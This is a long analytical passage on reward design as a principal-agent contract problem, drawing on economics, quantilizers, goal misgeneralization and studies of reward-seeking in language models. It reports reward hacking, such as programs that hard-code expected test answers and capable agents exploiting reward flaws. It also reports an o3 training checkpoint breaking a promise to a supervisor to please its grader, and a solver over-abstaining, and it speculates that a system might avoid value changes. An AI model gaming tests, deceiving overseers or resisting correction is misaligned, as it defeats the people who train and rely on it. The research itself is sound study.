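Let V(π) be the true value of policy π to the designer and R(π) its average reward. If the two are equal, a policy whose average reward is less than δ below the maximum loses the designer less than δ. For contracts, the general guarantee allows a loss of 0.263 at δ = 0.02. The bounds differ because the designer can use all of r as the agent's reward, whereas a principal who paid out all of r would have nothing left.

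Now suppose the reward and the true value differ by at most η on every policy. Let π* be the policy with the highest true value and π̂ the trained policy. Then

V(π̂) ≥ R(π̂) − η > R(π*) − δ − η ≥ V(π*) − δ − 2η

The first and last steps each replace a reward with a true value, or the reverse, which introduces an error of at most η. The middle step uses the agent's tolerance, δ. The designer therefore loses less than δ + 2η.

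With δ = 0.02 and η = 0.1, the bound is 0.22, of which 0.2 comes from the incorrect reward. If the designer multiplies the reward by k and the tolerance stays fixed, the bound becomes δ/k + 2η. A larger scale or more thorough training can reduce the first term but not the second, so an incorrect reward is a harder problem than an inexact agent.

The condition on η is also hard to meet, because it must hold for every policy, including unusual ones. A reward model may be accurate on ordinary responses and still badly overrate an odd one, and training tends to find whatever scores highly. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes an earlier finding that more capable agents often exploit flaws in the reward, scoring higher than less capable agents while achieving less of what the designer wanted. In such cases, reducing δ improves the bound but makes the actual result worse.

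The sharing step in the contract problem mixes some of the principal's true reward r into the payments. It is little help for designing a training reward because it requires measuring r, and a designer who could measure r for every outcome would train on it directly.

When measuring r is possible but expensive, the designer can measure it for a random one per cent of responses, multiply those rewards by 100 and give the rest zero. The average reward is the same as if the designer had measured every response, but the training signal is much noisier. Expense alone is therefore manageable, while being unable to measure r at all is a serious problem.

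### Incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that this is the normal situation. Their benchmark is a complete contract, which specifies the right reward for every action in every state of the world. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that for a language model, this would mean specifying the right reward for every pair of prompt and response, and there are far too many pairs to go through. A learned reward model assigns a number to each pair, but it is extrapolating for nearly all of them.

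Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield translate several of economists' remedies for incomplete contracts into reward design. One remedy is to sell the firm to the agent, so that the agent bears all the consequences of its decisions. In AI, this would mean giving the system the true human utility function. To approximate this, they suggest that a system for tagging photographs on a social network might also be rewarded for the network's size, advertising revenue, staff retention and press coverage. These measures would reflect some harms that tagging accuracy does not. But they are also proxies, and a single photo tag affects advertising revenue so little that a learning algorithm could hardly detect the effect.

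Another remedy is to weaken the incentives for whatever is easy to measure. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that a fixed salary for teachers can be better than pay based on test scores, because test-based pay draws effort away from teaching skills such as creative problem-solving. Similarly, if a self-driving car's reward for considerate driving is unreliable, its reward for speed may need to be weaker than the value of speed alone would justify.

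Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put most emphasis on the law and social norms outside a contract. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase that appears in its path. A human worker whose contract mentions only boxes will walk around it, because law, custom and the worker's reputation matter even where the contract is silent. No fixed rule about vases could replace these, since breaking the vase might be justified if the boxes held urgent medical equipment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need to draw on such outside norms.

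Language models know more than the robot in this example about what people expect of each other, because they have learned from a great deal of human writing on the subject. The penalty for drift helps preserve that knowledge during training. But a worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, while the system loses nothing unless the reward or the penalty happens to account for the damage.

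### Qualities that the evaluation misses

A designer can read every response a language model produces, so the action is not hidden in the usual sense. What often stays hidden is whether the response is any good. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmström and Milgrom's model to this problem. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among N qualities, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent acts as if it gave each quality the weight

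measured: λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i

unmeasured: (1 − λ)w_i

Here w_i is the designer's own weight for quality i, and r_i is that quality's weight in the evaluation. λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's objective, which the agent has partly internalised. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured quality, and usually puts in less.

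Suppose the designer cares equally about fluency, which the evaluation measures, and accuracy, which it does not. Set w_1 = w_2 = r_1 = 1, and let each quality equal the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split of effort gives the highest total quality, 1.414. At λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80 per cent of its effort on fluency and the total is 1.342. At λ = 0.9, it spends 99 per cent on fluency and the total falls to 1.095.

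They expect the problem to grow as systems use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact. If each tool and each pair adds one quality to check, ten tools give 55 qualities and a hundred give 5,050. An evaluation that covers five qualities per tool would then cover 91 per cent of them with ten tools, but only 10 per cent with a hundred. This calculation assumes that every interaction is equally important and needs a separate check, though one test of the finished work can cover many interactions at once.

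Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the designer wanted) is inevitable under any training method. Their model does not support such a strong claim. If the designer set every r_i to zero, the equivalent of a fixed salary, all the weights would be in the right proportion and the agent would divide its effort ideally. Wang and Huang rule this out by assuming that every r_i is positive. Setting the rewards to zero makes no sense as advice on training, because in practice rewards help to create both the agent's skill and its internalised objective. The model takes both as given, so rewards in the model do little except distort how the agent divides its effort.

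Only relative weights matter when total effort is fixed, so their claim that the agent puts too little effort into a measured quality whenever r_i is below w_i doesn't follow either. With r_1 = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the agent in the example still spends 78 per cent of its effort on fluency, well above the ideal half.

### Unknown behaviour and unlisted policies

The algorithm for robust contracts requires the cost and outcome probabilities of every action. A designer can sample responses from the current model and estimate how good they are, but can learn little this way about the policies that a different reward would produce. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem only because they assume that training reaches the exact optimum, which lets them calculate the trained policy directly from a formula.

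Listing the actions, which here are the network's policies, is even less realistic. A network that chooses between two answers to each of 1,000 prompts has about 10^301 deterministic policies, so an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of policies would take far too long to run.

An optimal contract can sometimes be computed even when the agent has a huge number of possible policies. In *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, Wu and colleagues do this in polynomial time for an exact, far-sighted agent. They work backwards from the last step, computing the cheapest payments that would bring about each action in each state, so they need a table of states instead of a list of policies. That table would be too large for a language model, because the state is the whole text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^50 possible texts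 of only ten tokens. The contract model also assumes that the agent can pick any action on the list, but a network can't adjust its behaviour in each state separately, because a reward for one response changes the shared parameters and so affects responses to other prompts.

### The best case for the analogy

Researchers still find the principal-agent comparison useful, and *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats a badly specified objective as a standard example of it. Defenders of the comparison can give up most of the contract model and still hold that the reward is a tool and need not equal what the designer values. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) says that a training signal gives an incentive for a behaviour if it makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the system reasons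 about rewards. Wang and Huang add that designers have an advantage over employers, because designers can often compute directly how a reward model responds to each quality.

Agarwal and colleagues also locate a cost that rewards cannot scale away, namely the cost of checking. They study a solver, which produces answers, and an auditor, which decides whether to check them. The solver gets r_A unless an audit catches a bad answer, in which case it gets r_M, and it gains an extra Ω from a bad answer (earlier training may have favoured persuasive guesses, for example). A good answer is better for the solver if

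probability of an audit × (r_A − r_M) > Ω

If the probability of an audit were fixed, a harsh enough penalty would always work. But the auditor is learning too. It earns r_catch for catching a bad answer, pays r_audit for every check and pays r_fp for a false alarm. The two are in equilibrium when

share of good answers = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp)

share of answers audited = Ω/(r_A − r_M)

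With Ω = 0.2, r_A = 1, r_M = −1, r_catch = 1, r_audit = 0.1 and r_fp = 0.5, the solver gives good answers 60 per cent of the time in equilibrium and the auditor checks 10 per cent of answers. A harsher penalty for the solver only makes the auditor check less often. If the designer lowers r_M to −3, the auditor checks 5 per cent of answers and the share of good answers is still 60 per cent. Better rewards for the auditor would raise that share in equilibrium, but training does not generally settle there, so Agarwal and colleagues keep changing the rewards as training proceeds.

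They tested this on a language model with seven billion parameters. The solver wrote a program or abstained, and the auditor tried to write a test that the program would fail. A bandit algorithm chose among eight reward tables by how well the trained pair scored on a separate scale of the designer's values. That scale gave 1 for a correct program that the auditor left alone, 0.5 for a faulty program that the auditor caught, 0.1 for abstaining and −1 for a faulty program that the auditor missed. After 80 rounds, the solver submitted faulty programs on 29 per cent of problems, down from 62 per cent. With fixed rewards, or with a solver trained alone, the share stayed at about 60 per cent.

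This result is good evidence for separating the reward from the designer's values, though it comes from one training run per method. The designer didn't use the algorithm for robust contracts, but found the rewards by trial and error, without knowing F or c. The result also relied on test suites that could show whether a program was correct, so the designer could measure true value unusually well.

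Abstaining is the opt-out action in this experiment, and the right reward for it was hard to set. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone and gave it a positive reward for abstaining, it abstained on almost every problem. The solver trained with changing rewards was also too cautious on a new set of 400 problems. It submitted faulty programs for 57 per cent of them, compared with 84 per cent under a fixed reward for correctness, but it abstained so often that it scored below the original model on the designer's own scale.

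## Does it matter that a trained system does not choose its shortfall?

An agent in a contract problem knows its options and chooses freely between those that are nearly equal. A trained system doesn't make that choice. It may fall short of the best reward because training ended too soon, because the better behaviour never came up in training, or because the optimiser is biased towards other solutions. One could therefore object that a theory about agents who choose nearly optimal actions doesn't apply to trained systems.

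Only the size of the shortfall matters in the proofs. If the shortfall is at most 0.02, the payment α = 0.55 in the three-action example earns the principal at least 0.405, whether the agent was indifferent, made a mistake or stopped learning. Gan and colleagues allow for a mixture of causes. They also consider the worry that ignoring the cause makes the leader too cautious, and reply that the leader's loss from this caution disappears as δ goes to zero. This requires a minor extra condition in their games but always holds for contracts.

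The objection therefore matters only if no small δ bounds the shortfall, or if the designer could do better by knowing its cause. The designer can sometimes find a bound by measurement. If the reward cannot exceed 1 and the trained system averages 0.97, its average shortfall is at most 0.03, whatever the cause. This bounds the loss only under the reward the designer used. To conclude that no other reward would do better, the designer also needs to know how far the system would fall short under the others.

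### A tolerance that changes with the payments

Bacchiocchi and colleagues fix δ before the principal chooses a contract. If the agent instead ignores any difference smaller than 4 per cent of the payment for success, α, then δ = 0.04α. A principal that tests this agent at α = 0.5 measures a tolerance of 0.02, for which the fixed-δ algorithm returns α = 0.55. But the tolerance at that payment is 0.022, so medium effort, with a shortfall of 0.02, becomes a δ-best response, and the contract scores 0.225 instead of 0.405.

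To rule out medium effort, the principal must raise α until 0.4α − 0.2 = 0.04α, which gives α = 0.556 and a score of 0.4. The algorithm can handle this if the principal knows the formula for the tolerance. Replacing δ with any positive linear function δ(p) keeps the exclusion condition linear in the payments and the welfare threshold the same for every action, so both halves of the proof still work. If the principal knows only that the tolerance never exceeds 0.04, it can use that figure throughout and guarantee itself a score of 0.36.

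In training, the relationship between reward and shortfall is unlikely to be so simple. Suppose a system has to make 20 two-way choices and gets a reward of 1 only if all of them are right. Random attempts succeed about once in a million, so there is a 99 per cent chance that the system gets no reward in its first 10,000 attempts. If that happens, it has learned nothing, and its shortfall is almost 1. The designer loses nothing by multiplying the reward by 100, but this doesn't help, because the system still gets only zeros.

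If the designer adds a small reward for each correct choice, the system can learn the choices one at a time. The best policy is the same with or without the added reward, but the shortfall is close to 1 without it and can be close to 0 with it. The corridor that Sowerby and colleagues tested is a milder case, in which penalising each step made the same policy faster to learn.

### The best reward for a limited agent

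If the shortfall depends on the reward, it makes sense to judge a reward by the behaviour it produces in a particular learner. In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, defined the optimal-reward problem in this way:

r* = the reward function r that maximises E[ F(h) ]

Here h is the full history of the agent learning from r in an environment drawn at random from some set. F is the designer's own score for that history. They call it "fitness" because they were interested in how evolution might produce animals' rewards. The reward affects the score only through the agent's behaviour, so the best reward need not resemble F.

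They tested this on a simulated animal in a six-by-six grid with a food box in each of two corners. A closed box always held food, but the food escaped unless the animal ate it in the step after opening the box. F counted the meals. After trying 54,000 reward functions, they found that the best one also rewarded a hungry animal for having a box half open, although a half-open box has no value in itself. Animals with this reward ran back and forth between the boxes, while those rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box and ate less. Some other reward functions led to even more box-opening but fewer meals, so the balance between the two rewards mattered.

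Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, linked the best reward to the agent's specific limitations. In their first experiment, a simulated bird looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird planned a fixed number of steps ahead, and the researchers could add a reward for actions it had not taken recently in its current situation.

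A bird that planned eight or more steps ahead could always see how to reach the worm, so the designer's own reward was already optimal. A bird that didn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. For birds in between, the extra reward helped, sometimes as much as two more steps of planning would have.

Three further experiments used birds that planned well but perceived or modelled their surroundings badly.

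| The bird's limitation | Worms per step with the designer's own reward | With the best reward found | With an optimal agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot see the worm from a distance | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| It cannot tell two dark locations apart | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| It doesn't realise that the wind depends on where the worm is | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

In the first of these experiments, a bird that moved at random ate 0.006 worms per step, about 700 times as many as one that planned for the designer's own reward. The best reward gave novelty almost seven times as much weight as eating. In the second experiment, the bird with the designer's reward kept entering and leaving the dark room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The best reward penalised it for being in places that its model predicted badly, so it took the longer route.

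These results are the strongest reason to care about the cause of a shortfall. A designer who knew only how many worms the bird missed could not tell whether to reward novelty or penalise confusing places. The worst-case approach does not use the cause of the shortfall, so its guarantee is general, but it can't exploit a weakness the designer understands.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limitations would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's own. This agrees with the case of free and accurate rewards, where the designer can give an exact maximiser their own values. For a limited agent, though, finding the best reward means running many agents with many candidate rewards, which would take far too much computation for a large language model. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis instead adjust the reward gradually while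 a single agent runs.

### A response with known probabilities

Sometimes the designer can predict how a system will fall short. The most useful example is the softmax response, a quantal response that also depends on a base policy ρ₀. The agent takes action a with probability

ρ(a) = ρ₀(a) · exp(u(a)/β) / Z

Here u(a) is the agent's utility from the action, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The agent nearly always takes its best action when β is very small and behaves much like the base policy when β is very large.

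This formula is the exact solution of the training problem with a penalty for drift. Using ρ, we can rewrite the objective, average utility minus β times the KL divergence from ρ₀, for any policy π as

β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π = ρ. A system that reaches this policy has a shortfall only if we measure its utility without the penalty.

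Now suppose the agent in the three-action example responds in this way, starting from a base policy that gives each action a probability of one third. The principal's average utility is then:

| β | α = 0.45 | α = 0.50 | α = 0.55 | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.279 | 0.350 | 0.402 | 0.53, giving 0.408 |
| 0.02 | 0.334 | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.54, giving 0.357 |
| 0.05 | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.329 | 0.45, giving 0.346 |

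At β = 0.05, the robust margin for δ = 0.02 is too large. Raising α from 0.50 to 0.55 increases the chance of success only from 0.683 to 0.731. The extra successes are worth about 0.021 to the principal, but paying 0.05 more for the successes that would have happened anyway costs 0.034. When β is smaller, the agent reacts more sharply to the same raise, and the margin is worthwhile.

A principal that doesn't know β still has a good reason to keep the margin. At α = 0.55, it loses no more than about 0.017 in any row of the table compared with that row's best payment, whereas at α = 0.45 it can lose 0.129.

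However, no small δ describes this agent. At α = 0.55 and β = 0.05, idling has a shortfall of 0.195, yet the agent still idles 1.2 per cent of the time. Higher payments make idling rarer but never rule it out. If δ is large enough to cover everything the agent might do, idling is always a δ-best response and every contract scores zero, although the principal gets about 0.33. The average shortfall here is only 0.01, so a guarantee based on the average, like those for learning agents, suits a softmax response much better than one that limits the shortfall of every action.

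### Choosing rewards for a softmax response

Wang and colleagues use the softmax formula to design rewards for language models. It explains why their best capped reward is B for responses above a threshold and 0 for the rest. A small increase in the reward for one response y changes the user's average utility, per unit of reward, by

ρ(y) · (user's utility from y − average utility) / β

The effect is positive if y is better than average for the user and negative if it is worse, so the threshold m has to equal the average that it produces. Wang and colleagues find it by solving

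sum over y of ρ₀(y) · w(y) · (user's utility from y − m) = 0

where w(y) is exp(B/β) for responses at or above the threshold and 1 for the rest. The left-hand side falls steadily as m rises, so a computer can find the solution by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. In the political example, with B = 3 and β = 1, the weight exp(3) is about 20.1 and the equation becomes

0.9 × (1 − m) + 0.1 × 20.1 × (2 − m) = 0

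The solution is m = 1.69, as before.

Nobody can compute this sum over every response a language model might give, so Wang and colleagues estimate it from a sample of the original model's responses, using ten per prompt in their main tests.

They tested the method by keeping the models' parameters fixed and using the reward only to steer the choice of words. One existing technique, ARGS, scores the most likely next tokens with a reward model at each step. Another, controlled decoding, uses a trained predictor of the final reward. The tests used two eight-billion-parameter models, prompts from two public datasets, HH-RLHF and SHP, and a publicly available reward model to represent the user's utility.

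| Model, prompts and technique | Original model | Steered by the unshaped reward | Steered by the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
| Qwen, SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Qwen, SHP, controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 |
| Llama, HH-RLHF, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama, SHP, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |

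Shaping helped in every row, but in five of the six its gain was smaller than the gain from steering by the unshaped reward. Wang and colleagues left out controlled decoding for Llama because it didn't improve on the original model even with the unshaped reward. The position of the threshold also mattered. For Qwen on SHP with controlled decoding, simply capping the reward lowered the average to 2.96, and placing the threshold at the original model's average gave 3.18, compared with 3.37 for the full method.

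The scores in the table come from the same reward model that guided the responses, so they could partly reflect its mistakes. GPT-4's ratings are a useful second check, but the two-thirds figure includes ties, so it is less impressive than it sounds. The paper also leaves testing the method in training to future work. Still, the results suggest that a designer can gain something by predicting the response, even approximately, instead of preparing for the worst one.

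### Falling short on purpose

The penalty for leaving the base policy stops a system from fully maximising its reward, which can be useful if the reward is wrong. Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, from 2016, rely on the same idea. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. A pure maximiser would pursue that goal even if doing so caused a crash.

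A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by utility and then samples at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. If q is 0.05, for instance, it imitates the best 5 per cent of what the base policy would do. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy, so for any kind of harm that is never negative,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (expected harm from the base policy) / q

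If the base policy does something disastrous once in a million tries, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 does so at most once in 50,000. The designer doesn't need to know what the disaster is or include it in the reward. But the base policy has to be fairly safe already, and the guarantee weakens as the designer asks for better performance. To reach a level of performance that the base policy achieves only once in a million tries, q has to be about one in a million, and the guarantee then rules out very little.

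A softmax response with capped rewards has a similar guarantee. If rewards lie between 0 and B, no response can become more than exp(B/β) times as likely as before. With B = 3 and β = 1, this factor is about 20, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.05.

A softmax agent reacts to the size of a difference in utility, while a quantilizer reacts only to the ranking of actions. Suppose the agent in the three-action example is a quantilizer with q = 0.5 and the same uniform base policy. It takes its favourite action two thirds of the time and its second favourite one third. The principal's best payment is just above 0.333, which ranks medium effort first and high effort second and gives the principal about 0.422. Paying 0.55 puts high effort first, but the principal then gets only 0.345. A payment just above 0.5 would produce the same ranking, so the robust margin is wasted.

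### Payments and training updates

A contract works by persuasion. When the principal raises α from 0.5 to 0.55, the agent compares its options and can change its behaviour before it has received anything. A training reward usually works only afterwards. The system acts, the reward function scores the result, and the training algorithm changes the system's parameters. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, the update is

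change in parameters = step size × reward × gradient of log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability of the action the system took. If the reward is positive, the update makes that action more likely. The system need not know that there was a reward, or have any view about it.

This makes the starting point important. Under the robust contract α = 0.55, high effort is better than medium effort by 0.02. Suppose the system chooses only between these two actions, has one adjustable score for each, converts the scores to probabilities with softmax, and follows the average policy-gradient update for 10,000 steps of size 0.1. If it starts with equal probabilities, it ends up choosing high effort 97 per cent of the time, but if it starts with a 1 per cent chance of high effort, it reaches only 1.6 per cent.

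The payments and actions are the same in both cases, but the second system hardly learns because it so rarely tries high effort. It takes medium effort 98 per cent of the time under a contract meant to rule that out. At α = 0.75, the difference between the actions is 0.1, and the second system takes high effort 99 per cent of the time after the same amount of training. A bigger margin can therefore work, but the designer has to base it on the starting probabilities and the length of training.

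The same problem affects contracts that depend on the past. In the two-task example, the agent does the first task because the principal would otherwise withhold the payment for the second. A deliberating agent can respond to this threat without seeing the principal carry it out, but a policy-gradient learner usually has to skip the first task a few times and lose the payment before the threat affects its behavior.

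Turner (2022) argues more broadly, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that policy-gradient training will not generally produce "reward optimizers", which the essay defines as agents that reliably prefer getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot is probably processing information about rubbish and bins at the time, so the update strengthens whatever led it to tidy up and doesn't automatically create a desire for someone to press the button.

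Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce reward optimizers because it selects for high reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Theorems that guarantee convergence to the highest reward don't show that training must produce reward optimizers, because they assume far more exploration than any real system could do. Turner therefore argues that designers should choose a reward for the behaviour it will reinforce, rather than treat it as a statement of how good an outcome is.

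Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that gradient descent typically does search for policies that get a lot of reward. If a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than trying to complete the task, so he usually expects training to favour that policy over time. Lukas Finnveden added that real rewards nearly always differ slightly from the intended task. For instance, a system trained on human ratings can almost always score a little higher by predicting what the rater will like.

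Steve Byrnes defended a weaker version of Turner's claim, that a system "won't necessarily" try to maximise reward. If reward and task completion go together in the first examples, a system may come to value the task itself. Once it understands its situation, it might avoid experiences that would change that value. The weaker claim seems safer, since the update rule can produce systems that try to maximise reward and systems that don't, and the arguments on each side depend on what the system encounters during training.

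In the later essay *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner revises part of the argument and admits that the original overlooked how much language models know before reinforcement learning begins. These models have already read about rewards, so they may reason about them early on, and training can then strengthen that reasoning. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce them spontaneously. Turner distinguishes them from systems that only find unintended ways to score well, such as by writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of computing them. Some readers replied that this distinction rarely matters in practice, because both kinds of system behave alike unless they can tamper with the reward.

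The contract model requires only that the agent's behaviour score within δ of the best, so the agent needn't want payments for their own sake. A robot that cares about tidiness can meet this condition as well as one that cares about the button. But the two would react differently if the designer changed the reward. A reward optimizer could adapt as soon as it learned of the change, as an agent does when it reads a new contract. The tidy robot would keep tidying until further training changed it, or indefinitely if its training had ended. *Two notions of a goal: target states vs success metrics* makes a related distinction between a system whose training has stopped, which only chooses actions, and one that keeps learning, which also changes its dispositions.

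## What do experiments show about which near-optimal behaviour training produces?

In the worst-case model, training may produce any behaviour that scores within δ of the best. A distributional model, such as the softmax response, gives each of these behaviours a probability, and some may be so unlikely that the designer can ignore them. To choose between the two models, the designer needs to know what training produces when many behaviours score about equally well.

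### Equal scores and different behaviour

In one experiment from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The copies' accuracy on ordinary test images hardly varied, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, but on pixelated images the standard deviation was about 2.4 points.

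A developer who chose among these copies by test score would therefore learn little about how well each performs on pixelated images. The worst-case model also assumes that a score leaves much of the behaviour undetermined. But the copies' accuracies clustered around an average instead of covering the full possible range, so a distributional model describes them better.

Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a more harmful version of the problem in agents trained on simple video games. In one game, the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. It still avoided obstacles well, so it had kept its skills but was using them for the wrong goal. Placing the coin randomly in a few per cent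 of the training levels made this failure much rarer.

When the coin is always at the end, "reach the end" and "reach the coin" earn the same reward. Training mostly produced agents with the first goal, rather than an even split between the two. This again supports a distributional model, but such a model would not have reassured the designer, because the likely behaviour was the one the designer didn't want.

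### Why a small shortfall in training bounds nothing elsewhere

The coin agent had almost no shortfall in training. To see why this didn't protect the designer, suppose the agent faces separate situations, and let ℓ(s) be its shortfall in situation s. If s makes up a share μ(s) of training and a share ν(s) of later use, then

shortfall in training = sum over s of μ(s) · ℓ(s) = δ

shortfall in use = sum over s of ν(s) · ℓ(s) ≤ C · δ

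where C is the largest value of ν(s)/μ(s). A situation that makes up a thousandth of training and half of later use gives C a value of at least 500, so even δ = 0.001 allows a shortfall of 0.5. If the situation never came up in training, C is infinite and there is no bound at all. A robust contract has the same limitation, because its guarantee assumes that the outcome probabilities F_a stay as they were when the principal computed it.

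Rare situations in training help only if the training objective gives them enough weight. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that a system that approximately maximises its average reward may still pursue the wrong goal, whereas one that approximately minimises its largest expected regret in any environment cannot. Suppose 1 per cent of levels have the coin somewhere other than the end. An agent that always runs to the end, missing the coin in those levels, scores 0.99 on average, within 0.02 of the best. But its regret in each of those levels is 1, so limiting regret to 0.02 in every level rules it out.

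This theorem belongs to the worst-case model because it covers every policy that meets the limit. In the paper's grid-world tests, agents trained on randomly drawn levels did learn the wrong goal. Methods that concentrate on high-regret levels were more robust, although they didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. They also need a way to produce a level where the two goals conflict.

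### Strategies the model already has

A language model begins reinforcement learning with many strategies it learned from text. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check such as a unit test scores each answer. It argues that RLVR mostly preserves the relative probabilities of the answers that earn the reward. The softmax formula gives the same result, because it multiplies the probabilities of all these answers by the same factor.

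Suppose a model solves a programming problem properly 9 per cent of the time, passes the tests with a shortcut 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. The proper solution and the shortcut each earn a reward of 1. Under the softmax model with a very weak penalty for drift, the trained model solves the problem properly 90 per cent of the time and uses the shortcut 10 per cent of the time. A designer who plans for the worst case must assume that it always uses the shortcut, because the shortcut also earns the full reward.

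Policy-gradient training without a penalty makes the difference larger. If the model has one adjustable score for each strategy and follows the average update in small steps, it uses the shortcut only 0.4 per cent of the time once it passes the tests 99 per cent of the time. Each update raises a strategy's score in proportion to how often the model already uses it, so the more common strategy's score grows faster. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer". If the model had started with the shortcut at 9 per cent and the proper solution at 1 per cent, it would have used the proper solution only 0.4 per cent of the time at the same pass rate.

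In experiments, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can lead a model to use different strategies for different problems, each learned from its earlier training data. The designer may then need a separate distribution over strategies for each kind of problem.

The length of training also affects which near-optimal policy an agent learns. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that agents move from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret. In a grid-world experiment, regret fell in sudden steps while a measure of the policy's complexity rose. If training stops between two of these steps, the agent is therefore likely to have the simpler policy, even if many other policies have the same shortfall. This and the language-model results support a distributional model, in which the probability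 of each near-optimal policy depends on the starting point and the amount of training.

### Measuring whose preferences a model follows

A model can also score well by working out what its grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, this model behaves the same as one that cares about their wishes. To tell the two apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about the grader's preferences cause its behaviour, and measures it by changing those beliefs.

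They do this by training the model further on invented memos, articles and textbooks that describe the grader's preferences. Stating a preference in the prompt would be less reliable, because the model might not believe it or might recognise that it is being tested. They generate about 4,600 documents for each set of beliefs. The documents describe only what the grader rewards and never show an AI system acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

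Changing one belief is not enough. A model that learns that the grader prefers a certain coding style may infer that users prefer it too, and adopt the style for their sake. Højmark and colleagues therefore train two copies of the model. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers style f and the users prefer the opposite; in the second copy's, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the users prefer f

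A positive number means that the model follows the grader. Most comparisons use log-odds instead of rates, because a rate already near 0 or 100 per cent can't move much further.

The method was tested on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. One version was trained to please the grader, one to please the users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version was trained to please.

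They then applied it to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. This run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The documents covered three coding-style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend's strength varied between evaluations. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and a fictional EU law, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over the run.

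In another test, the model could keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to complete a coding task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded completion and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards completion | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
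| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The 87 per cent is close to how often the late model broke its promise before it saw any documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. It nearly stopped breaking its promise when it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty. At the early stage, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

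In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results favour a distributional model, since training made one of several equally high-scoring strategies steadily more common. They also weaken one objection to treating a reward as a contract, which is that a trained system responds to a new reward only after trying it. The late o3 model changed its behaviour because of a new belief about the reward, without any training on the new reward.

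Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested. They could not rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one authority, and in some environments the models seldom recalled what they had learned. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect by applying the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result. The failed replication is a good reason not to assume that every training run favours reward-seeking, but it supports neither the worst-case nor a distributional model.

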